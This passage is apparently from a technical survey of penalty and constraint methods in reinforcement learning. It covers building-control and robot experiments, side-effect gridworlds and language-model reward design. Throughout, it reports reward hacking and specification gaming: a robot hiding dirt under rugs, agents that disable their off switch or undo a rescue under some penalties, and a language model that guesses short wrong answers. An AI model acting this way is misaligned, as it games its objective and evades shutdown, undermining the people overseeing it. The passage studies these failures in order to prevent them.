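Unlike a hinge, this penalty applies to even the smallest departure from familiar behaviour. But it can protect quantities that nobody listed, because it discourages unfamiliar behaviour regardless of what it might damage.

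In the paper's pandemic simulator, the departure penalty prevented reward hacking but achieved only about a fifth of the improvement that training on the true reward did. The policy sets the level of restrictions, and the proxy leaves out their political cost, which the true reward includes. The base policy earned a true reward of about −12.3. Optimising the proxy alone lowered it to −29.6, the best version of the departure penalty raised it to −10.2, and training on the true reward raised it to −2.7. In traffic control and blood glucose management, the penalty achieved more than four-fifths of the possible improvement. The researchers chose the best penalty weights by looking at the true reward, which a designer who doesn't know it could not do.

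Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst true reward that would still have the assumed correlation with the proxy. This gives a tighter guarantee:

> true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

With the numbers above, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.35 to 0.40. In their experiments, the method achieved better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and stayed competitive on the true reward.

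The designer still has to assume a value for r. Liu and colleagues tried several values and chose ones ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, but they note there is no principled way to choose. The true reward could also be arbitrarily bad in states the base policy never visits without affecting the correlation. They also tested a variant that assumes the true reward is built from a known list of features. It did worse on a reward with features missing from that list, a weakness hinges share.

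### Omitted objectives and faulty measurements

If the delivery company forgot to include parcel damage, it can start counting broken parcels and add a hinge penalty on that number. Throwing parcels over the fence to save time then loses its advantage, provided the count is accurate and the penalty's weight is large enough. The pandemic result suggests that naming the missing objective, where possible, can help far more than a general penalty on unusual behaviour.

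A faulty gauge is a different problem. If the gauge doesn't register the extra fuel that plan Q burns, the penalty is zero at any weight, and adding a second hinge penalty that uses the same gauge doesn't help.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a general version of this for language models trained with an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. The training record contains the prompts, the answers, the checker's verdicts and the model's own probabilities. It has the same distribution whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong, so no monitor that relies on the record alone can distinguish the two cases. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on that record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers.

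Penalties for departing from an earlier policy share this limitation. This is consistent with Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee, which assumes a correlation with the true reward that the checker's verdicts cannot confirm. Information about correctness has to come from another source. When Moya and colleagues audited some accepted answers and used the results to correct training, accepted errors fell and correctness rose. The delivery company could similarly compare its gauge with fuel receipts on some rounds.

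## Experiments in building control and simulated robots

A simulator provides the true temperature of every room and speed of every robot, so simulated experiments can test the theory of weights without measurement error. The most direct test is the heating and ventilation study that Chen and colleagues published in November 2026. They ran the same controllers with comfort as a hinge penalty and as a hard limit, changing nothing else.

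### The task and its score

The study uses the simulator of a public contest, which Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Smart Buildings Challenge*. One controller has to run buildings it has never encountered, with different sizes, floor plans, wall materials, ventilation layouts and climates. Every five minutes it reads the temperature of each zone, an area with its own air and heating valves, and adjusts the valves, the air supply and the hot water. An episode covers 30 simulated days, or 8,640 steps. The cost of each step is

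> 0.6 × comfort loss + 0.2 × energy cost + 0.2 × carbon emissions

The comfort loss is itself a conditional penalty. It is zero while every occupied zone is inside its comfort band, rises linearly up to 5 degrees outside the band, and rises faster beyond that. Each zone is weighted by its occupancy, so a cold empty room adds nothing to the loss. The score has no term for fresh air, but the simulator's fixed minimum ventilation settings prevent a controller from saving energy by shutting the air off.

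The contest supplies 30 training scenarios, covering six buildings in each of five climates. Chen and colleagues generated 48 more buildings with the same software to see whether a weight chosen on the training scenarios would also work on other buildings.

### A planner with a hinge and with a hard limit

The first controller in the study plans using model predictive control. It uses a simple heat model to predict each zone's next temperature under every setting it considers, and chooses the best setting for the next five minutes. Fixed rules handle slower tasks such as the morning warm-up.

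In the hard-limit version, the planner chooses only from settings that should keep every zone in its band. If none exist, it gets as close to the band as it can and only then minimises cost. In the hinge version, it may choose any setting but adds a penalty for each degree outside the band. The table shows the average cost per step, multiplied by 1,000. The comfort columns already include the factor of 0.6.

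| Planner | Comfort (30 training scenarios) | Energy and carbon | Total | Comfort (48 new buildings) | Energy and carbon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 0.16 | 8.34 | 8.50 | 0.59 | 10.47 | 11.06 |
| Hinge, weight 100,000 | 0.16 | 8.34 | 8.50 | 0.59 | 10.47 | 11.06 |
| Hinge, weight 10,000 | 0.16 | 8.32 | 8.48 | 1.10 | 10.39 | 11.49 |
| Hinge, weight 3,000 | 1.04 | 8.10 | 9.14 | 44.75 | 8.21 | 52.97 |
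| Hinge, weight 1,000 | 137.5 | 4.64 | 142.2 | 629.0 | 1.89 | 630.9 |

At a weight of 100,000, the hinge and the hard limit give the same results on both sets of buildings, as the exact-penalty theorem predicts. On the training scenarios, a weight of 10,000 is also enough to match the hard limit. At 3,000, the planner saves 3% on energy and carbon but causes more than six times the comfort loss, and its total is 7.5% worse than the hard limit's. At 1,000, it effectively abandons comfort, and the total is nearly 17 times as high.

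The collapse at low weights is probably worse because the planner looks only one step ahead. It counts the whole cost of warming a room now but only five minutes of the resulting comfort, even though the room will stay warm for longer. A planner that looked further ahead might work with a lower weight.

Some comfort loss remains even with the hard limit, because the limit applies to the predicted temperature, which can be wrong, and because sometimes no setting can warm a cold building fast enough.

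### What comfort costs

The planner's weight is in watts per degree, so it isn't directly comparable with the contest's comfort weight of 0.6. Chen and colleagues therefore estimated the shadow price in the contest's units by comparing the runs at weights of 10,000 and 3,000. Between them, the comfort column rises by 0.88, which is 1.47 before the factor of 0.6, while energy and carbon fall by 0.22. The estimate is

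> 0.22 / 1.47 ≈ 0.15

Giving up one unit of comfort saves 0.15 units of energy and carbon but incurs a contest penalty of 0.6, about four times as much. A controller should therefore keep the rooms comfortable to score well.

This figure is an average over a range of comfort levels. The same calculation between weights of 3,000 and 1,000 gives only about 0.015, so the first units of comfort given up save much more than later ones. The saving per unit of comfort right at the limit may therefore be higher than 0.15.

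For a building owner who values comfort less, a hinge can be a better choice than the hard limit. The researchers re-scored the same runs with smaller comfort weights, which was possible because the score doesn't affect the planner. At a comfort weight of 0.2, the hard limit was still as good as the best hinge. At 0.06, the hinge with a weight of 3,000 was 1.8% better, and at 0.02 it was 2.5% better. At 0.006, the hinge with a weight of 1,000 was 28% better. The comfort loss of 137.5 then counts for a hundredth as much, or about 1.4, while the planner saves 3.7 on energy and carbon. Its total is therefore 6.0, compared with 8.3 for the hard limit.

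The crossover is at the shadow price. When the weight on comfort is below that price, comfort costs more to provide than it is worth to the owner, but the hard limit makes the planner provide it anyway. The hinge lets the planner provide less comfort, but this helps only if the hinge's weight is suitable. If comfort has a weight of 0.06, the planner that was best at 0.006 has a total of 18.4, more than twice the hard limit's.

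### Why the tuned weight failed on new buildings

The best hinge weight on the training scenarios was 10,000, which beat the hard limit by 0.2%. On the 48 new buildings, the same weight was 3.9% worse than the hard limit, though the loss exceeded 1% in only six buildings. The loss was 11.6% in Phoenix and 4.9% in Minneapolis, with no change in Atlanta, Denver or Singapore.

Chen and colleagues explain this by the shadow price, which varies with building and climate. Their heat model suggests one reason for the variation. Warming a zone by one degree within a single step takes

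> 1/γ + G watts of heat

where γ is how strongly the zone's temperature responds to each watt and G is the heat that the airflow carries per degree. If a zone responds half as strongly, the first term doubles, and the penalty per degree has to rise accordingly before heating is worthwhile. A weight that is just sufficient for the training buildings can therefore be too low for a building with larger zones.

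A weight of 100,000 would have avoided the loss, since it matched the hard limit everywhere. The mistake was to pick the weight with the best training score when a much larger one was almost as good in training and safer elsewhere. Chen and colleagues prefer the hard limit in this situation because a hinge with a safe weight behaves the same way and the hard limit needs no weight. On the contest's hidden test buildings, the weight of 10,000 happened to be sufficient, scoring 0.01184 compared with 0.01185 for the hard limit.

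### Policies that have to learn

The planner can search for the best setting at any weight, but a learned policy has to learn good behaviour from rewards. For learned policies, the three treatments of comfort gave very different results. Chen and colleagues trained all the policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

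The first policy was trained on the contest score, with its fixed comfort weight of 0.6. The second used an adjusted weight, which multiplied the comfort term by a factor that started at 1 and rose while the average comfort loss in training was above 0.0003 per step. The third used projection, which replaced each action with the nearest one that the heat model predicted would keep the zone in its band.

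The table gives the total loss per step, with the comfort part in brackets, both multiplied by 1,000. The tests covered the first week of four scenarios held back from training.

| Training steps | Fixed weight | Adjusted weight | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
| 150,000 | 68.8 (11.3) | 67.1 (8.7) | 54.0 (0.12) |
| 400,000 | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
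| 1.2 million | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
| 3 million | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

The figures up to 400,000 steps are averages over three random seeds, and the later figures come from only two further runs per method. The ranking of the methods at 400,000 steps is uncertain because their results overlap across seeds. By the end, the two adjusted-weight runs had losses of 21 and 35, and the two projected runs had losses of 58 and 56.

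The policy trained with the fixed weight never learned to keep rooms comfortable. After 3 million steps, its comfort loss was about the same as at the first test. The weight was about four times the estimated shadow price, which is high enough that the optimal policy would have kept rooms comfortable. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the learning signal was too weak. All the zones in a building share one reward per step, so a violation in one zone makes little difference to the reward that its own action receives.

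Another possible reason is that the shadow price was measured on an efficient planner. Between 1.2 and 3 million steps, the fixed-weight policy's energy and carbon loss fell by 12.7 while its weighted comfort loss rose by 11.1. It therefore saved about 0.69 per unit of unweighted comfort loss, slightly more than the score's comfort weight of 0.6. A policy that wastes energy may be able to save a lot of it by neglecting comfort, which would improve its score even if the same trade would worsen a better policy's score. This explanation is tentative because it rests on two fluctuating runs, and some of the saving may have come from better use of energy.

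**The adjusted weight** did best, but it never settled at a shadow price. Its factor reached 19 to 30 within 400,000 steps and 50 to 61 by the end. It kept rising because comfort loss in training fell below the target only when the simulated building was almost empty. On the held-back scenarios, comfort loss was two to five times the target. The study did not test a fixed weight 20 or 50 times the contest's, so it can't separate the benefit of adjusting the weight from the benefit of a much larger one.

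Projection kept rooms comfortable from the start, with about 150 times less comfort loss than the other policies at the first test. But from about 1.3 million steps, its energy and carbon costs rose in both runs. The researchers ruled out random exploration because it was decreasing, and the restart of the optimiser at 1.2 million steps because the costs rose gradually. They have not found the cause, but one possibility is that the algorithm credits the action the policy proposed, while the building receives the projected one. Bad proposals that project to the same acceptable action then earn the same reward, so the policy cannot learn which was closer.

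All three learned policies did far worse than both planners on the contest's leaderboard, where lower scores are better. At 1.2 million steps, the policy checkpoints scored 0.0354 with the adjusted weight, 0.0499 with projection and 0.0585 with the fixed weight, while each planner scored about 0.0118.

### Hinge penalties on simulated robots

Results for hinges in learning are more favourable on robot benchmarks. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues tested their hinge method, P3O, against three established algorithms. PPO-Lagrangian uses an adjusted weight. CPO solves an approximate version of the constrained problem at each update, and FOCOPS finds the ideal constrained update, then fits the policy to it. In the Circle task, a four-legged robot earns reward for moving round a wide circle but must stay inside a narrower safe region. In Gather, a simpler robot collects apples and avoids bombs. The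 results are averages over five seeds.

| Task | Measure | P3O | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Reward | 254 | 214 | 190 | 232 |
| Circle | Cost (limit 50) | 46 | 58 | 28 | 35 |
| Gather | Reward | 4.57 | 3.11 | 3.49 | 3.14 |
| Gather | Cost (limit 0.5) | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

P3O earned the most reward on both tasks. Part of its lead on Circle probably comes from using more of the permitted cost, since PPO-Lagrangian used only 28 of the 50 units. On Gather, P3O and FOCOPS had the same average cost, so higher cost can't explain P3O's lead there.

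A navigation task in the same paper had separate limits for two kinds of obstacle, hazards and pillars. Agents with a hinge penalty for only one kind stayed within its limit but exceeded the other. An agent with both penalties met both limits but earned less reward. The unpenalised quantity suffered even though the designers knew about it and could measure it.

Later papers report weaker results for P3O. In 2025, Hazra and colleagues compared it with their own penalty, which gives a small bounded reward for staying inside the limit. They tested the two methods, which belong to the same family of algorithms, on robot tasks that included running, navigation and driving. P3O earned less reward on the running tasks, which the researchers attribute to the sudden change in its penalty's slope at the limit. Their own method had the fewest violations overall on the running tasks and on a second set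 of tasks with balls and cars, but slightly more than the best rival on the navigation tasks. They chose a different strength for the reward for staying inside the limit in each group of tasks, so these results partly reflect how cautious they wanted the agents to be.

### Combining a squared hinge with an adjusted weight

Two methods from 2026 add a squared hinge to an adjusted weight. The squared hinge takes effect as soon as the limit is violated, but its gradient is zero at the limit, so the adjusted weight is needed to hold the optimiser there. In the quadratic example, the primary loss is (x − 3)² and the limit is 1. Suppose the adjusted weight has reached 3 on its way to 4. That weight alone gives x = 1.5, and adding a penalty of 4 × max(0, x − 1)² lowers x to 1.1. Once the weight reaches 4, x is exactly 1 and the squared hinge is zero.

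*CSPO* also scales the squared hinge to the task, making the correction gentler where a small change in the policy greatly alters the cost, to avoid overshooting. The paper compares the method with 11 others, including P3O, on five running and four navigation tasks, with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, CSPO earned a reward of 1,692 at a cost of 7, compared with 1,255 at a cost of 24 for P3O and 607 at a cost of 23 for PPO-Lagrangian. CSPO also had the best reward within the limit on the navigation tasks. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, it earned 2,008, well below the 2,871 that FOCOPS earned within the limit, at a cost of 20.

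One competing method was the mixed linear and squared penalty that Gao and colleagues proposed in 2024. Its average cost was between 11 and 19 on all five running tasks, well below the limit of 25. This is consistent with its smoothed formula, which starts to penalise before the limit is reached. The lower cost usually came with lower reward.

The paper also counts violations during training, which final averages do not show. On PointGoal, a navigation task, PPO-Lagrangian finished at a cost of 22 but had about 112 violations during training, and took 7 rounds of training on average to get back within the limit. *CSPO*'s method had 66 and took 3 rounds. On Humanoid, however, it had 101 violations, while one rival had 36. A penalty on the final policy's cost is therefore weak protection if training takes place on a real machine.

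The other method, from Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), *PPO-EAL*, adds a term that responds to how fast the cost is changing. P3O's plain hinge does not need a very large or infinite weight, at least in convex problems, although the paper argues that penalty methods such as P3O do. *CSPO* and Hazra and colleagues both used a weight of 20 in their experiments.

### Why training can miss the right solution

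The exact-penalty theorem compares finished policies by their true average cost, but during training the algorithm can only estimate that cost from a batch of episodes. Wolf and colleagues point out that the slope of a penalty depends on estimates of both the size of the violation and the direction that reduces it, and that combining these estimates introduces bias.

With a hinge penalty, noise in the batch estimates has much the same effect as chance variation between episodes had in the quadratic example. The penalty applies only when a batch's estimate is over the limit. A weight slightly above the shadow price therefore lets the true average settle a little over the limit, and a much larger weight pushes it below. With larger batches, the true average settles closer to the limit.

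A strict penalty can also stop the agent from learning anything. *CaT* (2024), a study of walking robots, tested a method that ends an episode as soon as the robot breaks a limit. The method failed completely, although the best policy under that rule might have been excellent. The reason may be that an untrained robot always breaks some limit at once and so never experiences the rewards for walking.

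### From simulators to real machines

The building simulator is deterministic, so the same controller in the same building always gets the same score. Even the 0.2% difference between two planners is therefore real on those 30 scenarios. But the difference can change in other buildings, as the reversal on the 48 new ones showed. The new buildings also came from the same generator and use the same simulated physics, so testing on them can't reveal errors that the simulator makes in every building.

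Hardware tests are rarer. *CaT* trained policies in simulation and then measured how often a real robot exceeded its torque limits on stairs, a slope and a high platform. When the walking task itself was expressed as a set of constraints, the robot succeeded more often but also exceeded its torque limits more often. The paper also notes that a limit can suit one setting and make another impossible. For example, a robot that must keep its body horizontal can't climb stairs.

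Ding and colleagues moved a policy from simulation to a real robot arm that fits gears together, with no further training. They report more successful assemblies and lower peak contact forces. Building controllers have not yet had an equivalent test, but Goldfeder and colleagues plan to try the winning controllers in real buildings after the contest closes in January 2027.

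## Gridworld experiments on side effects and specification gaming

In the heating and robot experiments, the designers chose each penalised quantity in advance, such as temperature or torque. Between 2018 and 2022, several researchers tried to avoid having to specify these quantities. They instead penalised an agent for changing what it would be able to do later, reasoning that a robot that breaks a vase can no longer put flowers in it. They tested this mostly in gridworlds, small simulated worlds in which an agent moves between squares.

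### Counting lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the current state of the world with a reference state, the baseline. Their penalty at each step is

> weight × average over all states s of max(0, reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s from the current state)

The reachability of a state is 0.99^n, where n is the fewest steps the agent needs to reach it. A state 10 steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of zero. In the undiscounted version, every state the agent can reach counts as 1.

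This is a conditional penalty with no tolerance and a separate hinge for each state, so newly reachable states do not offset lost ones. If an action puts 30 of 100 states out of reach and makes 30 others reachable, the undiscounted penalty is 0.3 times the weight.

In one test, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box permanently into a corner, and a slightly longer one pushes it to the side. The agent cannot restore the exact starting position after either route. A simpler penalty, which measures only whether the agent can return to the baseline state, is therefore at its maximum for both, and the agent takes the shorter one. The relative reachability penalty is larger for the corner route, because the agent can no longer reach any state with the box elsewhere, so an agent with this penalty takes the longer route.

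For each penalty and test, the researchers tried eight weights and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true objective, which the agent never saw. The results therefore show how well each penalty can work at a good weight, but they don't show whether a designer could find that weight.

### Counting change in either direction

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), generates random reward functions and estimates how much of each reward the agent could still collect. The penalty for an action is

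> weight × sum over goals of |value attainable after acting − value attainable after doing nothing| / sum over goals of value attainable after doing nothing

AUP penalises the absolute change in what an agent can achieve, so gains count as much as losses and it is not strictly a conditional penalty. Gains are penalised to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent will be switched off in two steps unless it disables its off switch. It can achieve nothing once off, so disabling the switch can only increase what it can achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would be zero.

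The 2019 study tested this in five gridworlds. In each, the agent had to avoid one behaviour: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The baselines in the table differ in when the agent is imagined to have stopped acting.

| Penalty | Baseline | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
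|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP | Inaction at this step | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Inaction at this step | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP | Starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP | Inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

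Counting only losses changed the result of one test, the off switch. Krakovna and colleagues found the same effect when the baseline was inaction from the start. Agents penalised with the loss-only version of either measure disabled the switch, while those penalised with the two-sided version did not. Krakovna and colleagues also point out that a two-sided penalty can interfere with changes the designer wants.

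The AUP weight has an upper limit of 1 in these worlds. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 but ends the episode, after which the agent can pursue none of the random goals. The penalty for finishing therefore equals the weight, and if the weight is above 1, the agent never finishes. If the weight is too low, the side effects return. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which is the opposite of raising a weight until violations stop.

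### Interference and offsetting

The choice of baseline created new problems. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalised for changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues showed this with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that includes it. To avoid the penalty, the agent takes the dish off the belt, a behaviour they call interference.

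This incentive disappears if the baseline is the state the world would have reached without the agent, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that side-effects research uses such a baseline to measure impact, not to judge how well the agent performs.

This baseline can, however, lead to offsetting. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so rescuing it leaves the world different from the baseline, and the agent is penalised at every step. To avoid further penalties, the agent collects its reward, then puts the vase back and lets it break. All the two-sided penalties produced this behaviour with the inaction baseline. The undiscounted, loss-only version of relative reachability did not, because lifting a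 vase off a belt is reversible and removes no options. The loss-only (hinge) penalty therefore worked better in this test, although the two-sided penalty worked better in the off-switch test.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent receives a penalty for the rescue once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by reversing it. But this baseline can miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step. Both research groups therefore simulate what would happen later if the agent stopped after its action, and compare that with what would happen if it had stopped just before.

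Even with these simulations, an agent may have no incentive to prevent damage it has set in motion. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. The wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. From then on the broken vase is the default, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. Closing it does help if the penalty is measured against inaction from the start, and they recommend that baseline. But the same baseline made the other agent put the vase back on the belt. Neither baseline distinguishes the door case, where the agent should undo its effect, from the belt case, where it should not. Their experiments tested for side effects and interference but not for offsetting.

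The 2020 paper also gives a formal test for interference. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, with no task to do, it could score better on the side-effect term than by following the baseline policy. When the baseline is inaction from the start and the world is deterministic, doing nothing gives a relative-reachability penalty of zero. No policy can do better, so the agent has no incentive to interfere.

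"Doing nothing" is hard to define for a moving car, because letting go of the wheel causes a crash. A 2021 review, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, concluded that the baseline, the measure of change and the penalty's weight are each hard to choose in practice.

### Later tests

In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) removed the absolute value from the AUP penalty. This signed version penalises the agent for gaining options and rewards it for losing them. In the crate and person worlds, the agent followed the same policies as under ordinary AUP.

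This result is surprising, because an agent that wedges a crate in a corner loses options and should earn credit for the loss. The paper reports it briefly in an appendix without explaining it. Neither world has an off switch, and the treatment of gains matters most in worlds that do. The test is weak evidence for either rule, because both worlds were apparently too simple to show a difference between the two.

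In the same paper's main experiment, agents received a new objective after ten steps. The AUP agent did better than an unpenalised one on 78% of 1,000 random objectives in the crate world, but on only 49% in the person world.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP and related methods protect the agent's own options, not other people's. An experiment in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter. Its gridworlds draw on a Chinese story about a boy, Sima Guang, who smashes a water vat to save a child inside. The experiment used a penalty for negative effects only, with the stepwise inaction baseline.

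With nobody in the vat, the penalty raised the share of vats left intact from 4% to 99.5%. When a vat with a person inside stood in the way, an agent without the penalty smashed it to get past and so rescued the person in 98.7% of episodes. With the penalty alone, the agent left the vat intact and the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. Adding a reward based on the trapped person's situation raised it to 99.8%. In another layout with nobody trapped, the agent still broke about a third of the vats on average, even with the penalty.

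### SafeLife

The early gridworlds had dozens of states and usually one possible side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for creating or removing patterns. Green patterns unrelated to its task lie in the way, and many collapse if the agent disturbs them. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

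Wainwright and Eckersley tried a simple penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value. The table shows their results on levels with spawners. They measured side effects by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the agent, as a share of the patterns the agent could have affected.

| Weight | Creation: task completed | Creation: green side effects | Removal: task completed | Removal: green side effects | Removal: yellow side effects |
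|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 0.27 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.22 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 29% | 0.23 | 29% | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 3% | 0.07 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

At a penalty weight of 1.5, the agents were safer mainly because they did almost nothing. At 0.5, yellow side effects jumped because the agents interfered on a large scale, as the penalty rewarded them for destroying new cells and even the spawners. On levels without spawners, a weight of 1 was a better compromise. In the creation task, it cut side effects from 0.35 to 0.21, while the completed share fell only from 48% to 42%.

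A finer sweep of weights appears in Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, from a company that makes software for tracking experiments. In the creation task, agents could get fairly high reward or low side effects, "but not both". The sweep also gave each agent a combined score:

> 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores zero, and every agent in the creation sweep scored below zero. Under this formula, avoiding one unit of side effects is worth about 2.7 units of reward.

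In the removal task, the weight made little difference until it reached about 0.35. Performance then fell quickly, but side effects dropped to near zero only at higher weights, so both were poor at the weights in between. The best solution in the cosine example jumped in a similar way. In the navigation task, agents did not learn at any weight to walk through the robust yellow patterns and leave the fragile green ones alone. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also found that SafeLife agents with few side effects often did very little.

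A better measure of side effects can reduce this trade-off. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) adapted AUP to SafeLife using a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. The table compares the AUP agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | AUP side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP reward, relative to no penalty |
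|---|---|---|
| Creation, with spawners | 39% | 111% |
| Creation, static and easy | 28% | Higher |
| Removal, static and easy | About 75% | Similar |
| Creation, static with more green cells | 63% | Lower |

Turner and colleagues suggest that the AUP term may have helped the agent learn. This is possible because trained policies are seldom optimal, and a penalty can't raise the reward only when the policy is already optimal for that reward. They tested the agents on the same levels used for training, which makes the task easier. The agent with the starting-state penalty again did badly on levels with spawners, usually earning no reward. At a final weight of 0.5, the AUP agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

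The same problem has reappeared in newer agent training. *RLVP* (2026) calls it the "inaction trap". When every attempt at a task fails, the penalty may be all that distinguishes the attempts, and the easiest way to avoid it is to stop acting. The paper recommends penalising specific bad actions, such as running a destructive command, and never a lack of progress.

### The cleaning gridworld

The cleaning robot that Osei described in October 2026 was a test of specification gaming, so its designer knew exactly what to penalise. The world is a 5-by-5 grid with four squares of dirt and a bin. An episode lasts 40 steps, and the robot can carry one unit of dirt at a time. The sensor also counts rug-covered squares as clean, so its reading can rise from 20 to 24 without any cleaning. The true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

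Osei added a cost of 1 each time the robot covers dirt, and a cost of 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Each unit of dirt can then end up in one of four ways:

| Outcome for the dirt | Sensor gain (proxy) | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Covered with a rug | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picked up but not delivered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

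In every row, the sensor gain equals the true reward plus the cost. Adding up the rows for all the dirt gives an identity for the whole episode:

> proxy = true + cost

With a penalty of weight w, the total becomes

> proxy − w × cost = true + (1 − w) × cost

At a weight of 1, this total equals the true reward, although the agent never observes that reward. At weights above 1, covering dirt is worse than leaving it alone. Osei used a weight of 2, so the total was the true reward minus the cost. Training also included a bonus for moving towards the dirt or the bin. This type of bonus does not change which policy is best.

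The robot trained without the penalty covered two units of dirt and delivered none, while the one trained with it covered none and delivered two of the four units. The final sensor reading was 23 in both cases, so the improvement would not have been visible from the sensor alone.

Some of the reported details are inconsistent. The paper describes the penalised robot as free of both exploits, but reports a proxy gain of 3, a true reward of 2 and a cost of 1 for it, which means the robot finished holding one undelivered unit. For the unpenalised robot, a final reading of 23 implies a gain of 3, but the paper uses a gain of 2 when it checks the identity.

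The timing of the penalty may have contributed to the undelivered unit. Training discounts future rewards by 5% per step, so a penalty of 2 that is 20 steps away counts as about 0.7, less than the immediate gain of 1 for picking up dirt. The robot is also not told how many steps remain. The paper instead attributes the unfinished cleaning to back-and-forth movement near the edges of the grid.

The two robots also differed in their training. The penalised one trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations during training, and the true reward fell back towards the unpenalised level. This suggests that the penalty removed the reason to cover dirt, while the demonstrations taught the robot to deliver it. Osei did not test the penalty without demonstrations,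 and used one fixed layout for all training and testing.

The identity also implies that if a hard limit keeps the cost in an episode from exceeding K, the true reward is at least the proxy gain minus K. Osei has not yet trained a robot under such a limit. A robot that does nothing would also satisfy the limit, with both rewards at zero.

The identity holds only because Osei designed the world, knew both exploits and gave each a penalty. If the robot could also tip dirt into a crack that the sensor does not cover, the proxy would rise by 1 with no delivery and no penalty. The identity would then fail, and the robot could use that exploit freely at any weight.

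## Language-model experiments: paying a secondary reward only when the primary one is earned

The penalties discussed so far are meant to stop an optimiser from sacrificing secondary metrics for its main task. Language-model training often has the opposite problem. The primary objective, such as solving a mathematics problem, is hard, while a secondary one, such as keeping the answer short, is easy. A model trained on both may learn to earn the easy reward at the expense of the hard one.

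In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with one reward for a correct answer and an equal reward for an answer of fewer than 200 tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. One test question was to find the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21. A model trained only for correctness wrote 205 tokens of working and reached the right answer, 4. The model trained on the sum of the two rewards wrote 8 tokens and guessed 1.

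### How group-relative training scores an answer

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method for language models. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often 8 or 16, and a reward function scores each one. The algorithm then calculates each answer's advantage:

> advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

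Finally, it makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

An answer's advantage therefore depends on the rest of its group, which can produce odd results when the reward has several parts. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six answers, three correct and three wrong. With a reward of 1 for each correct answer, all three have an advantage of 1. The correct answers are 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens long, and a length penalty lowers their rewards to 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20. The group mean is now about 0.25, just above the longest correct answer's reward, so that answer has an advantage of −0.17. Training makes it less likely, even though it is correct and has a higher reward than any wrong answer.

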